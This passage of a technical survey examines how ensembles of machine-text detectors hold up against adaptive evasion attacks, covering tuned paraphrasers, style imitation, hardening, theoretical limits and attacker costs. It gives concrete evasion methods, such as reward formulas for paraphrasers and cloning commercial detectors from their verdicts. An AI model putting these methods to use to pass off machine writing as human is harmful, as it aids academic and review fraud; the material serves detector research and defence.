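| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

At least one detector had an AUROC of 0.83 or higher against each of the six tuned models. Tuning to RoBERTa-Large had no effect on DetectGPT, and tuning to DetectGPT slightly improved RoBERTa-Large's performance. On this evidence, a classifier and a DetectGPT-style detector seem to complement each other very well. However, the likelihood detectors had an advantage, because Nicks and colleagues ran them on the same model whose text they had to detect.

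*AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) defined its paraphraser's reward as one minus the average score of a panel of detectors, but trained six separate paraphrasers, each against a single detector. It tested each paraphraser on 300 AI-written news summaries. The one tuned to Originality.ai got 84% of the texts past GPTZero, 93% past OpenAI's classifier, 94% past Originality.ai and 100% past the other three. The shares that each detector still caught add up to 29%, so at least 71% of the texts passed all six detectors.

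That transfer result is impressive but has two weaknesses. GPTZero still had an AUROC of 0.84 on the rewrites and Originality.ai 0.80, so both could have caught more at a lower threshold. The system also generates several candidates and keeps the one with the lowest average detector score. If that average covers several detectors, some of the apparent transfer comes from selecting text that evades them jointly. The paraphraser tuned to OpenAI's classifier did worst, with an average of 32% across the six. That classifier already passed every unaltered text, so it provided little signal for tuning.

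Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that one detector, StyleDetect, held up even when the attack was tuned against it. StyleDetect compares a text's writing style with 100 samples from the suspected model. When they applied Nicks and colleagues' method to Reddit comments and tuned it against Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.66 to 0.34 for Binoculars, while StyleDetect stayed at 0.96. Tuning against StyleDetect itself also left it at 0.96. A real defender seldom has 100 samples from the right model, which gave StyleDetect an unusual advantage, but a second detector that used the same samples to compare meaning instead of style reached only about 0.65.

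Evading StyleDetect can also make text easier for likelihood detectors to catch. TinyStyler, an existing tool that rewrites text in a chosen author's style, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92. Rivera Soto and colleagues then trained a paraphraser both to imitate a particular human author and to evade a classifier trained to recognise its output. On single texts, it evaded every detector they tried, including StyleDetect. Neither style copying nor detector tuning alone had produced rewrites that evaded both kinds of detector.

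### StealthRL: a classifier and a likelihood detector together

Ranganath and Ramesh tuned their attack, StealthRL, to the sort of pair that Nicks and colleagues' results recommend. They trained a small paraphrasing model on the reward

1 − (0.6 · RoBERTa-Large + 0.4 · Fast-DetectGPT) + 0.1 · similarity

where both detector scores lie between 0 and 1, and the similarity compares numerical summaries of the original and the rewrite. The trained model rewrites each text once and makes no detector queries while doing so. The test used 14,656 machine texts from the MAGE collection, with thresholds set on 15,310 human texts. Binoculars, here running on two small GPT-2 models, and the MAGE detector were held out.

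The table shows the percentage of machine texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. "Best of several" means RoBERTa-Large picked the most human-looking of a few paraphrases, and AuthorMist is one of David and Gervais's single-guide paraphrasers.

| Rewriting | RoBERTa-Large | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | MAGE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 38.8 | 36.7 | 84.3 | 45.0 |
| Plain paraphrase | 11.1 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 72.0 | 28.4 |
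| Best of several | 5.8 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 66.6 | 21.7 |
| AuthorMist | 5.6 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 65.1 | 20.3 |
| StealthRL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 |

The mean catch rate fell from 45.0% to 2.4%, and two repeat runs gave 2.5% and 2.4%. If a defender had combined the two guiding detectors with an "any" rule, the pair would have caught at most 0.4% of the rewrites, at an FPR of up to 2%. So the two families' apparent independence gave no protection once the attacker tuned to both.

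The 2.4% is the average detection rate of four detectors working separately, not the rate for an ensemble of them. An ensemble that flags a text when any of the four does would catch at most 9.5%, at an FPR of up to 4%. Even this bound makes the ensemble look better than it is, because MAGE alone caught 27.2% at 5% FPR. The other three detectors would add false positives and catch almost nothing.

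The result also does not show whether the pair is harder to beat than its better member alone, which is what resistance means here. Testing that would require two more paraphrasers, trained in the same way but each on only one guide. The two single-guide attacks in the table don't provide this comparison, because they come from different methods and changed the texts' meaning much less than StealthRL did.

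### What StealthRL lost in meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh used several measures of how well a rewrite keeps the original meaning, and the results differ a lot. One measure, two-way entailment, uses a model that estimates the probability that one text follows logically from another. They ran the model in both directions and kept the lower probability, so a rewrite scores well only if it neither adds nor drops much content.

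| Measure | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level similarity (0 to 1) | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| BERTScore (0 to 1) | 0.926 | 0.868 |
| Two-way entailment (0 to 1) | 0.967 | 0.316 |
| Similarity of meaning, language model judge (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 2.64 |
| Writing quality, language model judge (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 2.51 |
| Perplexity | 25 | 149 |

StealthRL's reward includes sentence-level similarity, which barely reflects the damage to meaning that entailment scores show. The reward therefore did little to keep the attack faithful to the original text, especially since it gave similarity a tenth of the weight it gave evasion.

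A rewrite can lose entailment by leaving things out. Wang, Shen and colleagues, who re-tested StealthRL alongside their own attack, DEPO, print an example about a rower whom a celebrity wrongly congratulated on an Olympic gold medal. StealthRL's version keeps only the first of the original's five sentences, which says that she paid for her own trip and finished 20th. The original entails this version but not the reverse, so the two-way score falls sharply. Ranganath and Ramesh's automatic check would accept the rewrite, since it requires only that a rewrite have at least ten words and be no more than three times as long as the original. But the examples in Ranganath and Ramesh's own paper are close paraphrases, so not every rewrite is this bad.

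This loss of quality may not be necessary. Ranganath and Ramesh compared versions of the attack on a smaller sample, and the version with the reward they chose had a sentence-level similarity of 0.973 and a quality score of 4.10, about as good as a plain paraphrase. The three detectors in that test (all but MAGE) still caught only 5.0% of its texts on average. These figures are hard to reconcile with the much poorer quality on the full test. If they hold up, an attack can evade those three detectors together while preserving the meaning of the text, but the smaller test didn't include MAGE, the strongest of the four.

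### Text that scores as more human than people's

StealthRL lowered the AUROC of Binoculars to 0.055 and of Fast-DetectGPT to 0.089. Both detectors therefore usually scored its rewrites as more human than actual human writing, an even stronger effect than with the guided rewrites in the last section. The rewrites were worded much less predictably than the original machine texts, with a perplexity of 149 against 27.

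*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) suggests adding a second threshold to catch Binoculars scores that are implausibly human. This might work quite well against StealthRL as published, because its reward kept rising as the paraphrased text scored more human. An attacker who knew about the second threshold would reward scores in the middle of the human range. The threshold would also use up part of the false-positive budget.

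### What RADAR would add

In their re-test, Wang, Shen and colleagues found that StealthRL did not defeat every detector. They ran it on 1,600 machine texts from MAGE and scored the output with five detectors, including RADAR. The rewriting made the texts much easier for RADAR to detect. At its default threshold of 0.5, RADAR let through 28% of the originals but only 1% of the rewrites, and its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98.

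The MAGE detector looked nearly as strong at the same default threshold, passing 2% of the rewrites as human. At 1% FPR, it passed 79% of them, compared with 8% of the originals. MAGE gave the rewrites an average machine probability of 0.955, but some human texts score higher, so a threshold that passes 99% of human texts has to be above the scores of most rewrites. Both teams found that MAGE catches a small minority of StealthRL's texts at 1% FPR (9% in one test and 21% in the other).

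RADAR's 1% has the same problem, since its default threshold flags far more than 1% of human texts. Its AUROC gives an idea of how many more. If each loosening of a detector's threshold brings in fewer extra machine texts than the last, which is usually roughly true, then

AUROC ≥ (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

On the unaltered texts, RADAR had an AUROC of 0.72 and a TPR of 72%, so its FPR at the default threshold must be around 28% or more, which is too high for use in schools.

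The AUROC of 0.98 does allow an estimate at stricter settings. AUROC is the catch rate averaged over every possible FPR, so RADAR's average miss rate on these rewrites is about 0.02, and at most 0.025 allowing for rounding. A detector that misses a share m of the texts at an FPR of f misses at least as many at every lower FPR. Therefore

f · m ≤ 0.025

The inequality guarantees that RADAR catches at least half of StealthRL's rewrites at a 5% false positive rate and at least three quarters at 10%. At 1%, it doesn't guarantee that RADAR catches any.

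Suppose a defender flags a text if either MAGE, at 1% FPR, or RADAR, at 5% FPR, flags it. The pair would catch at least half of these rewrites and more than 90% of the unaltered AI texts, but it could also falsely flag up to 6% of human-written texts. MAGE alone, at 5% FPR, caught 27% of the rewrites in Ranganath and Ramesh's test, so adding RADAR would make a real difference.

The gain also depends on the kind of text. For each collection that Wang, Shen and colleagues used, the table shows the percentage of texts that passed RADAR at its default threshold. M4 is another public collection of machine text from many models, and the two RAID rows are different samples.

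| Collection | Unaltered | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 28 | 1 |
| M4 | 36 | 2 |
| RAID, first sample | 10 | 22 |
| RAID, second sample | 44 | 26 |
| Peer reviews | 10 | 43 |

StealthRL evaded RADAR fairly well on peer reviews without being tuned to it. On the second RAID sample, Wang, Shen and colleagues also set RADAR's threshold at 1% FPR. At that threshold, RADAR caught 66% of StealthRL's rewrites and 37% of the unaltered texts, which is the best evidence that RADAR can help under a strict limit on false alarms.

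These results all come from rewrites that were not tuned against RADAR. Ranganath and Ramesh never tuned StealthRL to a panel that included RADAR, and they leave larger panels to future work because each added detector slows training. RADAR is not especially hard to evade on its own, since the RADAR-tuned version of DEPO got 96% of RAID texts past it at 1% FPR while staying within DEPO's limit on lost meaning. It is still unknown whether a single rewrite that preserves the meaning can evade both RADAR and MAGE.

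StealthRL can't settle it, partly because its rewrites would fail that limit. Wang, Shen and colleagues measured an average BERTScore of 0.613 for them on MAGE, against the required 0.85, and a language model rated their equivalence to the originals at 2.94 out of 5. (Ranganath and Ramesh's own BERTScore of 0.868 is much higher, perhaps because the two teams computed it with different models.)

### A panel that includes RADAR

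In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) trained a small language model to write peer reviews that evade four detectors at once. They did this to produce hard training examples for PeerReveal, a detector that sorts reviews into human-written, AI-rewritten and fully AI-generated. The four detectors were RADAR, SEM-DETECT, ANCHOR and an earlier version of PeerReveal. SEM-DETECT and ANCHOR compare a review with AI-written reviews of the same paper. The reward counted only reviews that met requirements for format, length and quality.

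They avoided the weakness of a plain average by combining the four evasion scores, e₁ to e₄, as

E = (w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂ + w₃√e₃ + w₄√e₄)²

where each e runs from 0 (caught) to 1 (fully evaded) and the weights add up to 1. With two equally weighted detectors, fooling one completely and the other not at all earns 0.25 under this formula, while half-fooling both earns 0.5. A plain average would give 0.5 in both cases. The formula therefore pushes the generator towards reviews that do reasonably well against everything.

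RADAR had a weight of only 0.15, though. A review that completely evaded the other three detectors but that RADAR classified as AI-written with certainty would still score 0.85², or 0.72. To evade an ensemble that flags text when any one detector does, an attacker would want a stricter formula, such as the lowest of the four evasion scores.

The team also used that harsher kind of rule to build their test set. They searched automatically for ways of instructing models to write or rewrite reviews, and ranked each by the smallest drop it caused in any development detector's catch rate, so a method ranked high only if it hurt all of them. On the machine learning reviews in the resulting test set, SEM-DETECT scored a macro F1 of 34%, when guessing among three equally common classes would give about 33%. SEM-DETECT itself combines comparisons of a review's claims with perplexity, Fast-DetectGPT's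 score and two other textual signals. Part of its failure may come from confusing human reviews with AI-rewritten ones, since telling these apart is harder than the two-way verdicts elsewhere.

Training on the jointly tuned reviews and on adversarial rewrites of human ones raised PeerReveal's macro F1 on the full test set of 5,430 reviews from 70.5% to 82.4%. This score measures the hardened detector's performance, not how many reviews got past all four detectors in the panel. The generator trained only against the earlier, frozen version of PeerReveal, so the 82.4% doesn't show how the hardened version would perform against a generator tuned to it.

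## What extra evidence can add and the limit on any combination

An ensemble takes in a text and returns one verdict, so it is itself a detector, however many members it has. Any limit that holds for every possible detector also holds for every ensemble. One such limit depends only on how much human and machine writing overlap.

### The ceiling on every detector

Let h(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the text x, and m(x) the probability that a machine does, after any rewriting. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

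TV = ½ Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags form such a set. Its probability is the TPR under m and the FPR under h, so at any threshold

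TPR ≤ FPR + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* contains a limit on this area, which comes from measuring the area under the ceiling. The ceiling starts at TV when the FPR is zero, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at an FPR of 1 − TV, and stays there. The sloping part contributes (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) and the flat part contributes TV, which gives

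AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.4, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82, and none can catch more than 41% of machine texts at 1% FPR. Catching 90% at that FPR requires a TV of at least 0.89.

A detector can reach the 41% maximum only if 41% of machine texts fall in a group that contains only 1% of human texts. If no text is more than ten times as likely to be written by a machine as by a person, a detector's catch rate can't exceed ten times its FPR, so at 1% FPR it catches at most 10% of machine texts, whatever the TV.

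Adding detectors can bring an ensemble closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. Each detector reduces a text to a score and discards the rest of the information. The total variation distance between the joint distributions of scores for human and machine texts therefore can't exceed the distance between the distributions of the texts themselves, and adding a detector never reduces it. A new detector helps when its score preserves a difference between human and machine texts that the existing scores lose.

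### What the bound leaves open

Nobody knows the total variation distance for real writing, because there are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities from samples. The paper that derived the bound reports a simplified estimate, made by sorting all tokens into five groups and replacing each token with its group. By this measure, the distance between GPT-2's output and ordinary web text shrank as the model got larger, at every text length tested. This supports the paper's assumption that better models are harder to detect, but only weakly, because five groups preserve very little of a text and GPT-2 was trained only to continue web text. Later chat models are also trained to answer people, which may push their writing away from ordinary human prose.

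The bound is more informative in reverse, when a detector's results are used to find the minimum TV. If a detector catches 60% of machine texts at 1% FPR, the TV must be at least 0.59. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4, a recent version of the commercial detector, caught 97.3% of machine texts at 0.3% FPR, averaged over 19 tests. The TV for those texts must be at least 0.97, so the bound is no obstacle to detecting unaltered text of that kind.

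The same reasoning applies to StealthRL's rewrites. Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.055 on them, so reversing its ranking would give 0.945. By the bound, that requires a TV of at least 0.67 between the rewrites and human writing. StealthRL therefore evaded its detectors without making its text indistinguishable from human writing. An attacker who aimed for typical human scores instead of extreme ones could remove this evidence, and nobody knows how much other evidence would remain.

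TV also depends on whose writing counts as human. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language do not share one distribution of text, and that a model's output changes with its version and instructions. A general-purpose detector has to separate every plausible pair of human and machine distributions, and a good result on one pair guarantees little about the others.

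Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average FPR was 61.3%. An ensemble that flagged an essay when any detector did would have flagged 89 of them, and one that required all seven to agree would still have flagged 18 (20%). These detectors are old, and Schnell also describes a later one, built for a graduate admissions test, that separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly with no sign of bias against non-native writers. But if every detector in an ensemble mistakes the same group's writing for AI text, no way of combining them will protect that group.

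### Several texts from one source

The bound concerns a single text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a defender often has many texts from the same source, such as all the posts of one social media account. For n independent texts, the distance between human and machine collections grows roughly as

TVₙ ≈ 1 − exp(−nC)

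where C is a positive constant unless the two distributions are identical. The number of texts that a defender needs for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV of single texts roughly quadruples it. This does not contradict the bound, because ten texts taken together have a larger TV than one.

For example, when the TV is 0.4, a detector can catch at most 41% of machine texts at 1% FPR. Suppose a defender has a detector that reaches this limit, runs it on ten texts from one source, and accuses the source if the detector flags at least two. If the ten verdicts are independent, the defender catches 96% of machine sources and wrongly accuses 0.4% of human ones.

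Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 when it received two texts at a time, compared with 0.73 for one text. If scores roughly follow bell curves, averaging two independent scores would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides pooling must have helped, perhaps the many extra training examples that pairing creates. Longer texts were also easier to detect, even after paraphrasing, which lowered performance by about 15%.

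Pooling evidence from several texts is less reliable when the detector's errors on them are not independent. If a detector's false alarms all fall on the 1% of people whose natural style resembles a machine's, it will flag those people's texts repeatedly, and pooling will only make the false accusation look more certain. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that the defender then needs more of them. But they still treat human writing as a single distribution, so their result does not cover a person whose style is consistently unusual.

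Pooling also assumes that the source wrote everything in the same way. If a student uses a model for one essay in ten, an average over all ten mostly reflects the student's own writing.

### Writing style under attack

Pooling gives the same members more text. Another option is to add a member that measures something else, and writing style is the best-studied candidate. StyleDetect compares texts using a neural network trained to turn texts by the same author into similar lists of numbers, even when their topics differ. It held up when Rivera Soto and colleagues tuned a language model against it.

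Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried several attacks that rewrite existing text or steer a model with examples. The table shows AUROC on Reddit comments.

| Attack | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Examples of detected and undetected text | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

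The attack in the last row gave the model 16 texts with StyleDetect's classifications of them, and it didn't lower StyleDetect's AUROC. The team reports that StyleDetect also remained effective with examples from models other than the one it had to detect. These attacks change wording and predictability, and the style measurements don't seem to depend on either.

The attack that evaded StyleDetect was the team's own paraphraser, which imitates one person's writing from samples. They trained it to turn machine paraphrases of Reddit comments back into the human originals, then tuned it to evade a classifier that detects its output. To attack a text, they ran it through the paraphraser three times, each time keeping the candidates closest in meaning to the original.

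On single texts, this attack kept all nine test detectors near chance, including three versions of StyleDetect, RADAR and Binoculars. It used none of the nine as a guide, so an attacker would not need to know which detectors an ensemble contained. The rewrites' average sentence-level similarity to the originals was 0.85, compared with 0.93 for a plain paraphrase, so they lost some meaning.

Detection recovered when the team averaged each detector's score over many texts. A model tuned only against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with five Reddit comments, while the style paraphraser stayed hard to detect up to about 50. Five blog posts were enough to detect the paraphraser, which had trained on less formal Reddit comments. The Reddit comments averaged 58 tokens, so 50 come to about 2,900 tokens, the length of one long essay. A single essay that long might therefore contain a similar amount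 of evidence, though its passages are less independent because they share a topic.

These results probably overstate how well a defender would do. At each pool size, the team reported whichever of the nine detectors did best, which a defender could not know in advance. A rule that flags text when any of the nine detectors flags it would have to split its false-positive budget among them. The human comments in the test set also came from different authors, so the pooled human samples seem to have mixed many people's habits, whereas a teacher who pools one student's essays gets only that student's habits.

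### Members trained on rewritten text

Developers can also make a detector in the ensemble harder to evade by training it on the kind of text that attackers produce. RADAR does this with its own paraphraser, and *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) does it with commercial tools. *DAMAGE* comes from Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector, and examines 19 paraphrasing and humanizing tools. On academic text at a 5% false positive rate, the tools cut GPTZero's catch rate from 99.7% to 60.0%.

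They then trained a classifier on a small amount of humanized text, 0.68% of the training data, which they repeated 18 times to give it more weight. They ran both human and machine documents through the humanizing tools and kept the original labels, so the classifier could not treat rewriting itself as a sign of machine authorship. That mistake inflates results in one-sided tests. Including output from all the tools raised the false-positive rate, but using only the most fluent tools kept it low and still improved detection of text from the others.

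Masrour and colleagues then attacked their own detector by tuning a language model to produce text that the detector scored as human. They report that the detector remained fairly robust, and they credit its training on many tools at once. But they designed both the defence and the attack, as did the developers of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke. Pangram also failed on the rewritten abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested in 2026, which suggests that training on one set of tools does not guarantee protection against new ones.

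*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of hardening a classifier. The first adds altered machine texts to the training data. At 1% FPR, the classifier trained this way caught only 48.8% of machine texts that had been paraphrased or otherwise reworded without changing their meaning. The second cleans up each text, measures how much the cleaning changed it, and gives the classifier those measurements along with the text. This classifier caught 82.6%.

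Those figures need some caution because the test set was a tenth of a collection with 1,087 human texts, so a 1% FPR corresponds to about one misclassified human text. The conventionally hardened classifier was also trained on altered machine texts but unaltered human ones, the opposite of the DAMAGE approach, so it may have learned to treat alteration itself as a sign of machine writing.

### Content and ideas

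Most rewriting attacks have to preserve a text's meaning, so they change its wording and leave its content largely intact. An ensemble member that measures content should therefore be harder to evade. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds one around an existing detector, Fast-DetectGPT. A language model produces two new versions of each text, a simplified one that keeps the content and another that keeps the style but replaces the main points with a generic topic. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both versions. Triospect fits one three-dimensional bell curve to the scores of known human texts and another to those of known machine texts, then checks which curve a new text's three scores fit better.

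In effect, Triospect is an ensemble of three copies of one detector, each applied to a different view of the text. The table shows the percentage of machine texts caught at 1% FPR, with AUROC in brackets. The humanized texts come from human editors, three commercial tools and two kinds of rewriting by language models.

| Test | Fast-DetectGPT | Triospect |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 81% (0.913) | 84% (0.960) |
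| Humanized text | 31% (0.627) | 44% (0.850) |
| RAID, with its fixed attacks | 39% (0.800) | 61% (0.891) |

The content version accounts for most of the gain on humanized text. The two rewritten versions add no information about the source beyond what is in the text, but they expose a difference that a single Fast-DetectGPT score does not capture. Even so, Triospect misses more than half of the humanized texts at a 1% false positive rate.

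Triospect did not improve detection under synonym swaps. With Binoculars as its underlying detector, it made 118 errors, 19 of them false alarms on human texts, while Binoculars alone made 108. The scores of the original and the two rewritten versions had a correlation of about 0.8 under this attack, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 under the others, so the extra versions added little. None of these attacks adapted to the detector. An attacker who knew about Triospect could run its rewriting step on every candidate text and keep the one that scored as most human.

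Rajendhran and colleagues went further with IdeaLens, a detector that largely ignores wording. A language model reduces each document to an outline that lists its points and the role of each. The team trained a classifier on the outlines of about a million web documents, using Pangram's verdicts as labels. As a control, they trained the same model on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels, and called it ProseLens.

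IdeaLens caught 91.1% of fully machine-written documents at 0.6% FPR, and ProseLens caught 98.9% at 0.7%. Humanizing tools and other attacks cut IdeaLens's catch rate by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.6 for ProseLens and 4.9 for Pangram 4. IdeaLens was weakest against DIPPER. In one collection of student essays altered with DIPPER, it caught 77.6% of the texts, while ProseLens caught 97.1% and Pangram 4 caught 95.1%. The team suspects that DIPPER changes the content as well as the style.

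To evade a detector of ideas, an attacker has to change the ideas, which changes what the text says, but the change may be small. IdeaLens tends to score a point as human if it includes a source that a reader could look up or mentions a drawback, so an attacker could add such details and keep everything else. When people wrote stories from machine-made outlines, IdeaLens marked 16 of 50 as human, and 12 of those 16 contained speculative or fantasy elements, often events or details that the outline lacked. Nobody has yet tuned an attack against IdeaLens.

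Adding IdeaLens to an ensemble also changes what a flag means. When a language model wrote from a detailed human outline, Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the documents and IdeaLens flagged 6.8%. On the 50 human-written stories, Pangram 4 flagged 8% and IdeaLens flagged 68%. An "any" rule over both would flag a person who wrote every word but took the plot from a machine, and a person who planned every point but had a machine write it up. Whether either is a false alarm depends on the policy the ensemble enforces. An "all" rule would usually flag neither, and anyone willing to supply a detailed plan could get past it.

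### Text outside the training range

Hardening trains a detector on known attacks, but an attacker can respond with text unlike anything in the detector's training data. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, studied this for a contest to produce machine text that detectors mistake for human writing. Their entries took the top five places.

They first hardened a classifier on text from four language models, including text produced with the methods that had won the previous year's contest. Those methods had got 57% to 99% of texts past a similar classifier that hadn't been hardened, depending on the model, but they got at most 2.5% past the hardened one. Imitating the human texts in the detector's training data also failed, with less than 1% passing. But about 80% of texts passed when Claude Opus 4.7 moved away from the training data by writing in an older literary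 register.

Adding real human prose from the imitated period to a detector's training data can make evasion easier. Galat and Rizoiu predicted that adding about 1,000 passages from old books to the human training data would cut the pass rate to 20% or less, but it rose to 85%. They think the detector learned to treat old-fashioned prose as human without learning to separate real examples from imitations. They did not try adding machine-written prose in the same register, which might have fixed this, since DAMAGE found it best to put both human and machine documents through each tool.

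They also tested three classifiers trained on the contest's own data, without the hardening texts. The table gives the percentage of machine texts that passed as human at a threshold of 0.5 for these three and the hardened classifier.

| Machine text | Hardened classifier | Three unhardened classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Older literary register | 85% | 11–28% |
| Stripped-down wording | 0% | 90–98% |
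| Unusual narrative form | 65% | 97–100% |

In the top two rows, the hardened and unhardened classifiers each catch the texts that the other group misses. If a text were flagged whenever any of the four classifiers flagged it, at most 11% of the older-register texts would pass, and none of the stripped-down ones. The unhardened classifiers' success with the older register also shows that those texts contained evidence of their origin, so the total-variation ceiling does not explain the hardened classifier's failure there. None of the eleven kinds of text in that comparison reliably got past both groups.

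Galat and Rizoiu later developed an unusual narrative form, and its pass rates against each classifier imply that at least 60% of those texts passed all four. The classifiers' complementary errors had made the combination look strong, but only against the attacks tried before then.

Galat and Rizoiu then selected texts as an adaptive attacker would against an "any" rule. For each of the contest's 20 topics, they scored their candidate texts with eight detectors (the four classifiers, two likelihood detectors and two language models acting as judges) and picked the text whose highest machine score was lowest. On 17 topics, the chosen text scored below 0.5 on all eight. Setting the thresholds for a 1% FPR across the whole ensemble would probably make evasion even easier, because most of the thresholds would have to rise.

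The contest gave the attacker more freedom than most writers have, because each text only had to cover a topic, without preserving the meaning of an original. The test also used only 20 topics and mostly one model. The narrative form also has to suit the subject. On a topic that called for a music criticism essay, the hardened classifier gave all 14 attempts a machine probability of 1.0, apparently because the narratives still had the structure of an argument.

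## What evading an ensemble costs

Galat and Rizoiu got texts past all eight detectors on most topics, but they had to score every candidate eight times to find these texts. An ensemble may still be worth running if evading it takes enough work.

The attacker's cost has three parts: tuning a rewriting model, which happens once; rewriting each text, which takes computing time and sometimes detector queries; and whatever meaning or quality the rewrite loses. The first two add up to

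cost per text = T/N + u

where T is the cost of tuning, N is the number of texts the tuned model goes on to rewrite, and u is the cost of rewriting one of them. Lost meaning stays outside the formula because spending more doesn't necessarily reduce it. T is a heavy cost when N is 1 and a negligible one when N is a million.

| Feature of the ensemble | Tuning | Each later text | Loss of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
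| More members | Rises in proportion | Rises only if the attacker checks each text | Rises if fewer faithful rewrites pass |
| Verdicts without scores | Adds the cost of building a copy | Little change | No direct effect |
| Query limits | Takes longer | Block attacks that search afresh for each text | No direct effect |
| Secret members | Attacker must tune to substitutes | No change | No direct effect |
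| One random member per text | Same as for the full panel | Little change | May fall, since a rewrite need not pass every member |

### Tuning to a panel

The published settings of StealthRL, the attack that Ranganath and Ramesh tuned to two detectors at once, allow an estimate of T. Ranganath and Ramesh went through 10,000 machine texts three times and generated eight rewrites of each text every time, which makes 240,000 rewrites. Every detector in the panel scores every rewrite, so

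T = 240,000 × (g + c₁ + … + cₙ)

where cᵢ is the cost of one score from member i and g is the cost of generating one rewrite and learning from it. Two members need 480,000 scores and five need 1.2 million. The scoring cost grows linearly with the size of the panel if the members cost about the same to run, and a slow member can cost more than several fast ones. Ranganath and Ramesh left Binoculars and the MAGE detector out of training partly for this reason, and partly to see whether the attack would transfer to them.

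The tuned model makes no detector queries when it rewrites a text, so the number of detector scores needed per text falls quickly as it rewrites more texts. The 480,000 scores used in tuning come to about 33 for each of the 14,656 texts in the test, but only about half a score each over a million texts. A third detector would raise that only to 0.72, assuming that tuning against a larger ensemble takes no more than 240,000 rewrites, which may be wrong.

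Each added member also increases the defender's computation. Unless it screens texts first, the defender runs every member on every text, including those from people who aren't trying to evade detection. After checking 240,000 texts, it has run the ensemble as often as the attacker did in training. Work on image classifiers suggests that the defender may need more computation for training as well. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) found in *Strength in Numbers* that stronger attacks beat plain ensembles. The gain in robustness came from training the whole ensemble as a single model on attacks against itself, not from combining networks that had each been trained separately on such attacks.

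The attacker spends T only once if the ensemble stays the same. A defender who retrains often could force the attacker to spend it repeatedly. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *GradEscape*. They trained a small paraphraser to evade a detector, then retrained the detector on 200 of the paraphraser's outputs, which cut the share of news texts that passed to 11%. A second paraphraser, made by the same method, brought it back up to 71%. Training a paraphraser took less than 50 minutes, so retraining the detector added little work for this attacker.

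Retraining can also make a detector less accurate on unaltered texts. Gu, Li and Hu (2026), in *MASH*, retrained a detector on the output of their own attack. The share of rewrites that evaded detection fell from 92% to nearly zero, but accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, and on essays it fell from 99.7% to 30.6%.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

StealthRL learns from numerical scores, so a defender might return only a verdict. An attacker can still use the verdicts to train a copy of the detector. Meng and colleagues submitted 2,000 texts to Sapling, a commercial detection service, kept only the verdicts, and trained their own classifier to reproduce them. They then tuned a paraphraser to evade that classifier, which they could examine in full. The queries cost about $10 for each of two collections of text. The attack raised the share of machine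 texts that passed Sapling from at most 3% to 45% in one collection and 58% in the other.

The same approach got 66% and 79% of texts past Scribbr, another service, even though the team could not work out what kind of model Scribbr used. These figures use a threshold of 0.5 rather than a fixed false positive rate, and Scribbr has since adopted stronger detectors.

MASH also works without scores, since its training uses only which side of the threshold each text falls on. Gu and colleagues got an average of 89% of texts past two commercial detectors, again at default thresholds, and spent less than $20 on queries for all their commercial tests.

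Hiding scores therefore adds little to T. At Sapling's price of about half a cent per query, the 240,000 scores that StealthRL needs from each member would cost about $1,200, compared with $10 for the verdicts used to make the copy. An ensemble returns one verdict per query however many members it has, so adding members would not raise the cost of the verdicts unless a larger ensemble is harder to copy.

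Query limits work well against a different type of attack, which searches for a new set of changes to every text. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, four such methods needed between about 1,000 and 18,800 queries per text. One of them, TextFooler, needed about 2,900, though Meng and colleagues measured 500 to 700 for it. If a service allowed 100 queries a day, TextFooler would need 29 days for one text at 2,900 queries. Collecting 2,000 verdicts to build a copy would take 20 days, and after that the attacker would need no more queries. An attacker with several accounts could finish sooner.

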